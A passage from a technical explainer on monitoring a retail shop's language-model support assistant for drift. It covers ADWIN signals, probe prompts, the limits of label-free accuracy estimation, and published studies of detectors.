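X_t is the exchange, F_{t−1} is the record of everything before it, and φ_t is the scoring rule. The score S_t can therefore depend on earlier messages. For example, S_t could be 1 if a customer repeats a question the assistant has already answered, and 0 otherwise.

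The formula lets φ change over time, but a team using ADWIN should keep it fixed. If the team upgrades the program that sorts requests by topic, the measured topic shares may jump even when the requests haven't changed, and ADWIN would raise the same alarm as for a real change.

### Eight signals

| Signal | Number for each item | Can reveal | Can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request length | Characters, capped at 1,000, divided by 1,000 | Customers who paste in whole emails | A new topic with messages of the usual length |
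| Request language | 1 if Spanish, otherwise 0 | Customers from a new market | A switch between two other languages |
| Request topic | 1 if about a lost parcel, otherwise 0 | The depot fire | A new problem within the topic |
| Embedding distance | Cosine distance from the reference average, divided by 2 | Requests unlike the earlier ones | New requests that lie at the usual distance in another direction |
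| Answer length | Characters, capped and divided | A model that has become curt or wordy | Wrong answers of the usual length |
| Refusal | 1 if the assistant refuses, otherwise 0 | A stricter model, or more forbidden requests | Refusals that move from one kind of request to another |
| Valid format | 1 if other software can read the answer, otherwise 0 | Answers that break the shop's order system | Wrong content in the right format |
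| Token entropy | Average over the answer, divided by ln 20 | A less certain model, or harder requests | Confident mistakes |

Scores from an LLM judge would fit the same range, though the judge makes errors of its own.

Language is worth monitoring as a separate signal because a model's reliability can depend on it. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, set a confidence threshold above which one model's English answers would be right 95% of the time. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales. Language detectors often fail on messages of one or two words, so the shop could leave those out of the signal.

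The shop could sort requests by topic using keywords, a trained classifier or clusters of embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) use k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide reference embeddings into clusters, then assign each new text to the nearest cluster. On three text collections, sensitivity to change grew with the number of clusters and levelled off at 6 to 10 clusters.

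Each cluster gives ADWIN one signal of 0s and 1s. A completely new topic is still assigned to the nearest old cluster, where it may look like slight growth in a familiar topic. It would also raise the distance to the nearest cluster centre, so the shop should watch that distance too.

Cosine distances run from 0 to 2, but most requests may fall in a small part of that range. Suppose the average distance rises from 0.30 to 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 100,000 earlier requests, the variance form needs about 840 new ones to detect the rise if the shop divides the distances by 2. If the shop caps them at 0.6 and divides by 0.6, it needs about 420.

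Counting refusals by matching phrases such as "I can't help with that" takes little compute, but the count drops to zero if an update changes the wording. A small classifier is better at recognizing reworded refusals.

Format checks can be too lenient. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of versions of Anthropic's Claude models, found that one version wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. Wrapped output can still be valid JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, so the check should also require the fields that the shop's software expects.

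Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). For one token it is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Some providers return only the 20 most probable tokens, so the entropy is summed over those and can't exceed ln 20, about 3.0. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) compared ways to summarise the entropies of a whole answer and found no single best one. For GPT-OSS 20B on one set of maths problems, total entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.91, against 0.77 for average entropy. But the total grows with the length of the answer, so the shop would have to cap it, and an alarm might only mean that answers had become longer.

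Many teams can't get these probabilities at all. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues received them from only 164 of the 710 endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, although Memoli Buffa and Del Corro write that most services expose them. Some endpoints returned probabilities for only 5 or 8 tokens. If a provider cut its list from 20 tokens to 5, the measured entropy would fall even though the model was the same.

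### Changes that leave every average in place

ADWIN compares averages, so it misses any change that doesn't change the average of its signal. Suppose half of the assistant's answers have 400 characters and half have 600. After an update, half have 100 and half have 900. Customers now get much shorter or much longer answers, but the average is still 500, so ADWIN raises no alarm.

The shop can detect the change by feeding ADWIN each answer's squared deviation from the old average length. With lengths divided by 1,000, the squared deviation is 0.1² = 0.01 before the update and 0.4² = 0.16 after it. The squared deviation can't exceed 0.25, so the shop can multiply it by 4 to use ADWIN's full range. With 10,000 old answers in the window, the variance form then cuts the window after about a dozen new ones. A shift in the average also changes the squared deviations, so the shop should watch the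 lengths as well to know which kind of change it has found.

Range indicators are easier to explain to staff. If a signal is 1 for answers under 200 characters and 0 otherwise, its average would jump from 0% to 50% here. With several ranges, the shop can also catch changes in the distribution's shape that leave its average and spread the same.

A change in the relation between two features can do more harm. Suppose 20% of requests are in Spanish and the assistant always replies in the customer's language. Then a caching fault starts sending answers to the wrong customers:

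| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in Spanish | 20% | 20% |
| Answers in Spanish | 20% | 20% |
| Answers in the customer's language | 100% | 68% |

If the fault shuffles answers at random, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them match the customer's language by chance. ADWIN would detect no change in either of the first two rows, but it would cut its window on the third after about 20 answers.

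Researchers have constructed similar cases. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes cross-shaped data in which the labels of the two diagonals swap, but the mean, the variance and the distribution of each separate feature stay the same. In simulations for *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022), an offline method caught changes in mean and variance but missed a change in correlation, which a multivariate method detected.

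The match signal depends on someone having thought to compare the two languages. Tracking cluster shares takes less foresight, because a cluster is a region defined by many features together, and its share can change even when each feature's average stays the same.

ADWIN can also watch a projection, which is a weighted sum of the features. This helps when many components of an embedding each move slightly, because the small shifts can add up. A projection's average depends only on the features' averages, so watching it can't reveal a change that leaves those averages the same. Watching the square of the projection can reveal some of these changes, such as a change in correlation. If two features x and y have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3, then (x + y)² averages 2.6. If the correlation falls to 0, it averages 2.0.

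*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) reviews monitors that use principal components, which are projections along the directions in which the data vary most. It warns that monitors of whole distributions react to changes in any feature, even one that is unimportant for the task, but hardly react to changes in small groups. The shop can monitor a small group with a separate detector.

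### Twenty detectors at once

Suppose the shop sorts its requests into 20 topics and runs one ADWIN on each. After 100,000 stable requests, one topic rises from 1% to 2%. With a single detector at δ = 0.002, the variance form needs about 3,100 new requests. For 3,120 of them, m is 3,026, σ² is 0.0102 and ln(2/δ') is 9.35:

ε_cut = √( (2/3,026) × 0.0102 × 9.35 ) + (2/9,078) × 9.35 = 0.0079 + 0.0021 = 0.010

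That is about seven and a half hours of traffic. The Hoeffding form would never cut the window, however long the topic stayed at 2%, so rare topics need the variance form.

Each extra detector can add false alarms. With a test after every 32nd request, δ = 0.002 limits one detector to about 4 false cuts a week and all twenty to about 87. If the shop gives each detector a twentieth of δ, or 0.0001, the limit for all twenty falls back to about 4. This is the Bonferroni correction, another use of the union bound.

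The correction raises ln(2/δ') from 9.35 to 12.35, so each detector needs about 4,200 new requests, or ten hours of traffic. With 1,000 detectors, each would need only about 5,600.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* states that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. However, its detailed counts for batches of up to 200 items show no reduction in false alarms. Even without the correction, the tests in question raised false alarms on an average of less than one day in 30, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the correction can do.

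The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg approach limits the share of reported changes that are false, so it requires less evidence for each change when many streams change together. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) extends both approaches to streams that run indefinitely and may change at different times. Its rules need a running measure of evidence from each detector, which ADWIN's cuts don't supply, so simply dividing δ among the streams is the practical choice.

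Topic shares add up to 100%, so when one rises, others must fall. A big shift may set off several detectors at once, and staff should treat the alarms as one incident.

### Whole embeddings in one test

The shop can use a two-sample test to check whether a batch of recent embeddings and a reference batch could come from the same distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance use the distances between individual texts, so they can detect changes in spread or in relations between features. The shop can also train a classifier to distinguish old texts from new ones. If it succeeds more often than chance would allow, the batches differ.

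Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, compared five methods for detecting shifts on three text collections by adding more and more texts of one kind. It recommends one of the five, a classifier, as the default. On food reviews, where the two kinds of text overlapped heavily, maximum mean discrepancy was not very sensitive, and counting how many embedding components had shifted detected no shift.

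These tests require choosing a batch size, which ADWIN avoids. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, the population stability index, which compares two histograms, raised false alarms on 29 or 30 of 30 days with batches of 50 or 100 items, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200. A test that compares all features together can also miss a change in one of them, which may explain why maximum mean discrepancy detected so little in that study. Only one of the 14 features, people's age, shifted, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days.

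An alarm on whole embeddings also gives staff little information about what changed. A sensible setup runs ADWIN continuously on a few signals with clear meanings, and a two-sample test daily to catch changes that nobody thought to measure.

### One customer with 200 requests

Suppose 1% of requests are about lost parcels, and then a business customer installs a script that asks about its parcels 200 times a day. The share of requests about lost parcels rises to almost 3%, and ADWIN raises an alarm within three hours, even though the number of customers with a lost parcel has hardly changed.

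The assistant can cause a similar effect. Xie points out that users adapt their next prompt to the previous response. If an update makes the replies about parcels less helpful, customers ask again, and parcels make up a larger share of requests. This looks like an input shift, although the model caused it.

Thinning the stream, for example to one request per customer per day, helps here too. For input signals, the monitor should use the first message of a session, because the assistant can't yet have influenced the customer. The monitor can instead combine each session into one value, such as the share of answers that were refusals. Either way, a customer who sends 200 messages in one session counts as much as a customer who sends one message, and the values come closer to the independence that ADWIN assumes.

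This leaves fewer values. If 10,000 requests come from 4,000 customers, ADWIN takes 19 hours instead of seven and a half to detect the rise from 1% to 2%, again with 100,000 old values in the window.

### Probe prompts

When answers become shorter, the model may have changed, or customers may have started asking simpler questions. The shop can distinguish these causes by sending the assistant a fixed set of requests, called probe prompts, at regular intervals. Because the probes never change, a lasting change in the replies must come from the assistant.

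| | Live answers change | Live answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe answers change** | The assistant has changed | The assistant has changed in a way too small or too rare to show in the traffic |
| **Probe answers stay the same** | The customers have probably changed | No visible change |

This conclusion is only probable because the fault could be in a part of the live system that the probes bypass. The shop can also send each probe twice, once through the full assistant and once straight to the provider's model. If only the full assistant's replies change, the cause lies in the shop's own prompt, documents or software.

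*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 50% to 76%, and its answers became 22% longer.

Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all the numbers composite. It would have looked almost perfect if the probes had included only composite numbers. A probe set therefore needs questions whose correct answers differ, and the shop should track each kind separately.

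The two versions had different labels, so the study didn't show that a model can change while keeping the same name. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT more closely, with monthly and daily questions from 21 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

Later researchers made probes much cheaper and more sensitive. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the reply's first token. This costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices and can detect a single step of further training. But it doesn't measure whether customers are getting worse answers.

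For endpoints that return no probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues proposed another method in 2026. They look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so the reply varies even at the least random setting. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

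ADWIN could watch such prompts too, but a simple average might hide the change. If one tie breaks towards the first token and another towards the second, the pooled share of first tokens stays at 50%. The shop could ask each prompt twice and record whether the replies agree. Agreement rises from 50% to 100% whichever way the tie breaks. With 500 earlier pairs in its window, ADWIN would cut the window after about 40 new pairs.

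Leshin and colleagues send 800 short requests per check and compare the embedded replies by energy distance. In controlled trials, they changed the model family, the version, the serving software and the numerical precision, and detected each change at the next check. A small cut in temperature, the setting for randomness, took 18 checks to detect. On live endpoints, one provider's replies shifted at nearly every check, so a test this sensitive might give the shop constant alarms about changes that don't matter to its customers.

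Some teams replay ordinary test questions. *PRISM* (2026) reruns a full test suite every day against a company's deployed assistant and treats any newly failing test as drift. This can produce many false alarms, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the shop had 100 tests and each passed 98% of the time, at least one would fail on 87% of days. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

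A pass rate is steadier but can conceal changes that cancel out. Suppose an update makes the assistant refuse 5 of 100 probes that it used to answer, and answer 5 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate doesn't move. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that would catch this, the share of test requests whose type of outcome differs between versions:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

The outcome for request x is g, such as an answer, a refusal or a transfer to a human. In this example, D is 10%. D would not reflect a wrong refund amount, because the outcome is still "answer", so the shop should also compare the content of the model's answers with known correct answers.

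D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that, of the two models in the 2023 comparison, one gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of repeated questions and the other to 7.0%. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. ADWIN can also estimate this chance level if the shop records a 1 whenever a probe's outcome differs from its reference outcome.

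In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the average of seven traits stayed flat while two of them clearly shifted. Kaplan also trained a model on harmful advice. Its answers barely changed when it reasoned before replying, but the change appeared when reasoning was switched off. The shop's probes should therefore use the same reasoning setting as its live assistant.

Adding questions usually gives more information than rewording the same one. Kaplan writes six versions of most questions but counts them as one unit, because the answers are correlated. The number of times to run each question is harder to fix in advance. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) withdrew an earlier set of fixed numbers and now recommends a pilot. The suggested number of runs is four times the variance between repeated answers, divided by the variance between questions. That rule is for telling questions apart, and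 differences between questions matter much less when a monitor compares each question with its own past.

The shop should shuffle the probes in every round. If the hardest ones always come last, a split by ADWIN in the middle of a round can look like a fall in quality. The shop also has to update the expected answers whenever its policies change. Otherwise, an assistant that correctly applies the new 14-day returns period would start to fail its tests.

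## If correct answers never arrive, what does an alarm say about accuracy?

Suppose the shop stops paying its checkers, so no one marks the assistant's answers right or wrong anymore. The shop still has every request and answer, so it can run ADWIN on their lengths, topics, refusals and token entropies. The staff want to know whether the assistant still gets about 90% of its answers right.

### The same traffic with four times the errors

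Of the assistant's 10,000 answers a day, 1,000 are wrong. About 3,000 of the right ones tell customers that their refund will go to their bank card. One night the shop starts paying refunds only as store credit, but nobody updates the prompt. Customers keep writing the same kinds of requests and getting the same kinds of answers. The 3,000 refund answers are now wrong too, so the error rate has risen from 10% to about 40%.

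The shop computes every label-free signal from the requests, the answers or the model's internal calculations, and all of these have the same distribution as before. The signals therefore do too, and so does any decision based on them:

P(alarm | new policy) = P(alarm | old policy)

If a monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary months, it will also raise an alarm in 2% of months after the change. Neither an alarm nor a month without one is then evidence about whether the new policy is in effect. The equation holds for any detector and any amount of data.

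Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the model or the shift, unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy only if they also determine P(Y|X), the distribution of correct answers for each input. Measuring accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise points out that more unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of P(X), the distribution of inputs, but can't reveal which rule produced the labels.

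In practice the traffic may differ slightly, for instance because a few customers write back to complain. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, expresses the limit on detection in terms of total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A test's chance of detecting a change can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most this distance. If the distance between a month of traffic under the old policy and a month under the new one is 0.05, a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate detects the change at most 7% of the time. If the distance is zero, no combination of a model's uncertainty scores can detect the change better than chance.

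How much this matters depends on how often correct answers change while inputs stay the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors rely on inputs and correct answers often changing together. That assumption is fair for a factory sensor, where a worn part affects both the readings and product quality. It is weaker for a support assistant, because the shop can make thousands of answers wrong by editing one page of its terms and conditions.

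### A large shift that does no harm

The shop opens in Spain with a big advertising campaign, and the share of requests in Spanish jumps overnight from almost nothing to 15%. The variance form of ADWIN has already processed 100,000 requests, and it cuts its window about 45 requests after the jump, which takes less than seven minutes. But if the assistant is as good in Spanish as in English, its error rate is still 10%.

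Kanneganti and colleagues call this "pseudo drift", in which the inputs change but the model treats each input as before and performs just as well. They define real drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and predictions, which a monitor can observe without labels. The Spanish requests meet both definitions, because any change in the inputs also changes that joint distribution. The new refund policy quadruples the errors but doesn't meet either definition.

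Detecting a change in the inputs is the easier part of the problem. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites a 2020 result by Hinder and colleagues that, under broad conditions, universal detectors exist for changes in unlabelled data. A team whose model gets enough traffic will therefore get many alarms about real changes, but it needs a further assumption to link any of them to accuracy.

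### One count of messages, two error rates

The depot fire shows how much that assumption matters. Before the fire, 10% of customers who ask about a missing parcel have a parcel that is truly lost, and the message "my parcel has not come" makes up 26% of these requests. Suppose the assistant tells all of these customers to wait, so it is wrong in 10% of cases. After the fire, the message's share rises to 44%.

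If this is purely an input shift, each message is as good a clue to a lost parcel as before. The parcel is lost in 31% of cases with this message and in 2.7% of cases with any other, so the new error rate is

0.44 × 31% + 0.56 × 2.7% = 15%

If the change is a prior shift, customers word their messages as before, a share of 44% means that 40% of the parcels are lost, and the error rate is 40%.

Both explanations fit the same message counts exactly. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one kind of shift must get it wrong under the other. The shop could find out which explanation is right by ringing the depot, but not by collecting more messages.

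### Accuracy from confidence

If the shop has good reason to think that only the inputs have shifted, it can apply the old error rate for each kind of request to the new mix to estimate the new overall error rate, much as it could with lost parcels after the depot fire. This works only for kinds of request that appeared in the old data, so it can't cover requests from the first Spanish customers.

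A model's confidence can fill that gap if the model is calibrated, because average confidence then equals accuracy. Suppose 80% of requests are routine and 20% are hard, and the assistant's confidence is 0.95 on the routine ones and 0.70 on the hard ones. The average is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

The estimate stays correct when the mix of requests changes, as long as the confidence remains calibrated on the new requests. The table shows what happens when it does and when it doesn't:

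| Traffic | Average confidence | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% routine, 20% hard | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% routine, 50% hard | 0.825 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 30% unfamiliar requests, with confidence 0.95 but only 60% right | 0.915 | 8.5% | 19% |
| Old requests, new refund policy | 0.90 | 10% | 40% |

Confidence already lies between 0 and 1, so the shop can feed it to ADWIN directly. Given 100,000 earlier answers, the variance form would detect the rise in hard requests after about 155 new ones. It would also detect the unfamiliar requests after about 1,600 new answers, but in that case average confidence has risen. A team that discards alarms about apparent improvements would discard this one, even though the error rate has nearly doubled.

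Such overconfidence is common. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on new kinds of data. Language models have the same problem. Brom found that a confidence threshold set on English answers failed in most other locales.

Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, which doesn't need a calibrated model. It uses old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. If 10% of the assistant's old answers were wrong, and 10% had a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 18% of new answers fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 18%. The shop could give ADWIN a 1 for each answer below the threshold and a 0 for the rest. With 10,000 old answers in the window, ADWIN would detect the rise from 10% to 18% after about 420 new ones, or an hour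 of traffic.

On various image and language datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' estimates. Many of the shifts involved corrupted images, such as blurred photographs, or new subgroups of familiar categories, which don't change the correct answers. The method also assumes that the old threshold suits the new data. It would fail in the third row of the table, just as average confidence does, because the wrong answers there have high confidence.

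### ADWIN on a neural network's uncertainty

A monitor that only has to raise an alarm needs a number that rises when errors do, not an exact estimate of accuracy. Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, gave ADWIN a network's uncertainty in place of its errors. They measured uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. For a classifier, they ran each input 50 times, averaged the predicted probabilities and took the entropy of the result. When ADWIN detected a change, they retrained the network with recent labels.

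Baier and colleagues first tested their method on two synthetic streams with known changes. It found every change that affected the correct answers, with average delays of 133 and 247 items, and raised no false alarms. KSWIN, a detector that tests each input feature separately, reacted within 66 and 50 items but raised 17 and 11 false alarms. The researchers created all of these changes by altering the distribution of some features, so the tests included nothing like the refund policy. They say their method can't detect a change in P(Y|X) when the inputs stay the same.

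They also used ten real datasets, covering insects, gas sensors, electricity prices and network attacks, among other things. These have no agreed change points, so the experiments measured how well the network predicted after retraining. On the eight classification datasets, the average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was:

| When the network was retrained | Average score |
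|---|---|
| Never | 0.31 |
| At even intervals | 0.45 |
| When ADWIN found a change in uncertainty | 0.49 |
| When ADWIN found a change in the true errors | 0.50 |

ADWIN did almost as well when it monitored the model's uncertainty as when it monitored the true errors, and it needed no labels to raise an alarm. But a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings achieved more than three quarters of the same gain over no retraining. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that retraining helps than that ADWIN chose the right times to retrain.

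Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data Streams*, asked whether a better measure of uncertainty would improve detection. They compared five measures on seven real datasets: four of insect data and one each of gas sensor readings, electricity prices and webcam images of Venice. The simplest measure was the entropy from a single pass through an ordinary network. The others were Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG (which samples many versions of a network's weights) and ASH (which removes weak activations).

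| Measure | Average score without retraining | Average score with ADWIN | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.28 | 0.42 | 6,821 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.42 | 7,339 s |
| Ensemble | 0.28 | 0.42 | 15,653 s |
| SWAG | 0.29 | 0.43 | 9,036 s |
| ASH | 0.28 | 0.42 | 6,890 s |

SWAG was much better calibrated than the others on nearly all of the datasets, yet its average score was only 0.01 higher. A likely reason is that ADWIN reacts to changes in average confidence, not to its level. If a network always overstates its confidence by ten points, ADWIN can still detect a fall in that confidence. Poor calibration therefore makes confidence a bad estimate of accuracy, but it need not prevent a useful alarm unless the overconfidence grows on the new inputs.

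The score is also too coarse to show small differences between detectors. When Winter and colleagues compared SWAG's retraining times with evenly spaced ones, SWAG did clearly better on three datasets and clearly worse on two. On the Venice images, more than 40 retrainings raised the single-pass network's score only from 0.532 to 0.537.

They set ADWIN's δ separately for each dataset, at values from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰. Used this way, δ is a tuning parameter and no longer a usable bound on false cuts. One problem is the signal's range. ADWIN expects values no higher than 1, but entropy over six possible answers can reach 2.6 bits unless it is rescaled. Range can't explain the setting of 10⁻¹⁵ for electricity prices, because entropy over two possible answers never exceeds 1 bit. Dependence between neighbouring items is a more likely cause there.

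These networks had only three to five layers, and the shop can't switch off random units in a model it rents. The single-pass result is still encouraging, because token entropy is the nearest equivalent for a language model.

Later researchers kept the idea and varied the signal or the test. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several privacy-protecting networks and monitors it with ADWIN or KSWIN. It avoids relying on a single network's probabilities because they can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, used the chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. The test detected drops in accuracy in three image-recognition networks, including a transformer,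 under simulated drift. The limit from the refund example applies to all of these methods. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accepts this limit and aims only to detect changes that alter the inputs.

### Harmful shifts without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to raise alarms only about shifts that increase errors. Their starting point was a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which compares a model's errors in use with its errors on earlier data. That method controls false alarms under any kind of shift, but it needs a label for every item. Amoukou and colleagues replaced the labels with the output of a second model:

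1. They train the second model on old labelled data to predict, from the input alone, how large the main model's error will be.
2. They choose a cut-off on this prediction, and flag every input above it as a probable large error. On the old data, at most about 20% of the flags may be wrong.
3. In use, they track the share of inputs flagged so far and subtract the share of false flags in the old data. The result is a lower estimate of how common large errors are.
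4. They raise an alarm when this estimate, minus a margin for chance, exceeds the old rate of large errors plus its own margin and any increase that the user is willing to tolerate.

The second model can predict errors poorly as long as it ranks most of the bad cases above most of the good ones.

Suppose the shop builds such a monitor from its old verdicts, counting each wrong answer as a large error. The second model flags 10% of requests: 8% where the assistant was wrong and 2% where it was right. The other 2% of requests with wrong answers have no flag. Leaving out the margins, the alarm goes off when the lower estimate exceeds 10%:

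| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but right | Lower estimate | True error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 2% | 8% | 10% | No |
| More hard requests | 20% | 2% | 18% | 20% | Yes |
| New requests that look hard but are easy | 20% | 12% | 18% | 10% | Yes, falsely |
| New refund policy | 10% | about 1% | 8% | 40% | No |

The method guarantees that, however long it runs, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user sets. This is much stronger than ADWIN's limit for a single step. The guarantee assumes that the average rate of false flags since the start of use never exceeds the rate in the old data. The third row violates this assumption, but the fourth satisfies it. The guarantee therefore holds for the fourth row, but it limits only false alarms, so the method could still miss the refund errors.

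Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption in experiments with labels and found that it held about half the time. When it failed, the excess of false flags was often below one percentage point. Subtracting that excess from the estimate would restore the guarantee, but measuring it requires labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that the assumptions behind purely label-free methods are hard to validate and that these methods usually need many samples. Their own method therefore uses some labels.

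The main experiments used a more sensitive version of the test. It compares the lower estimate with the old rate of flagged errors, here 8%, instead of the full error rate of 10%. Its guarantee covers only an increase in flagged errors. If the second model flagged a larger share of the same number of errors, the test could raise an alarm even though the assistant was no worse.

In one experiment, researchers left certain groups out of the training data for four prediction tasks, such as house prices and bicycle hire, and then brought those groups back, producing more than 7,000 shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The label-free version caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

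Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a model for each US state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The test caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the misses may come from concept drift, because people with the same job and education can earn different amounts in different states. An alarm from this test was therefore good evidence of a harmful shift, but the absence of an alarm did little to rule one out.

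Some detectors catch more harmful shifts but raise more false alarms. Detectron trains a second classifier to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it on new data. In a comparison on health survey data with 8,593 new items, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The method of Amoukou and colleagues caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

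Their test also averages over everything since the monitor started, so a long quiet period dilutes the effect of a new fault. If the share of flagged requests is 10% for 100 days and then doubles, the less sensitive version of the test needs at least another 25 days to raise an alarm. ADWIN would detect the same doubling within hours, but it would lack the guarantee for the whole run and would react just as readily to the harmless requests in the third row of the table.

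### Indirect evidence in practice

Naveed and colleagues found that production monitoring relies heavily on signals of this kind as stand-ins for accuracy, including distances between distributions, breached thresholds and scores from other models. They conclude that existing approaches are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm. Only eight of their 94 sources address the lack of labels, mostly with substitute measures, and how far to trust those measures remains an open problem. One of the two sources that monitor concept drift is about CDSeer, the detector from *Time to Retrain?*, which avoids the impossibility result by having people label some of the data.

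Evidence that the monitors work is also scarce. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing these signals with later labels or expert reviews on a sample that includes cases the monitor didn't flag. If the shop reviewed answers only after alarms, it could learn how many alarms were harmless, but it might never find the refund errors, because they cause no alarms. To find them, it would also have to review answers from weeks when every signal was steady.

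## What have tests on language model traffic found?

Very few published studies have tested ADWIN on a language model's output. The most detailed, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), tested whether detectors can tell that a model is losing track of a long conversation. It tried ADWIN, CUSUM, DDM, Page–Hinkley and EWMA, which tracks an average that gives recent values more weight. None of them gave a dependable early warning.

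A detector can miss a fault because its signal carries no information about the fault, because it has no stable period to compare with, or because it gets too few values. All three happened in this study, and more traffic would fix only the shortage of values.

### Accuracy over 100 turns

The main experiment used dialogues of 100 turns. At each turn a user reports some events and asks a question. In the warehouse dialogues, the user might report at turn 7 that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and ask at turn 8 how many it now holds. Other dialogues are about budgets, laboratory containers and project milestones. A program tracks the true state and computes the exact answer at every turn.

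GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues under two conditions. In one, the model saw the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state, which the program had written. The difficulty of the questions changed at scheduled turns in 18 dialogues and stayed the same in the other 12.

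| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions don't explain the fall, because in dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary. The experiment can't separate the effects of the transcript's length, the number of updates and the model's own earlier mistakes, because the summary removes all three at once. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of keeping the model's own replies. On 48 arithmetic problems that a user revealed piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when Şenol left its earlier replies out of the conversation and 69% when they stayed in.

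These models are not strong by the standards of late 2026. Şenol also considered Gemma 4 31B, but it got too many of the hardest questions right to fit the experiment's difficulty scale. Current leading models would probably keep track for longer, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to them.

### Why the answers became more alike

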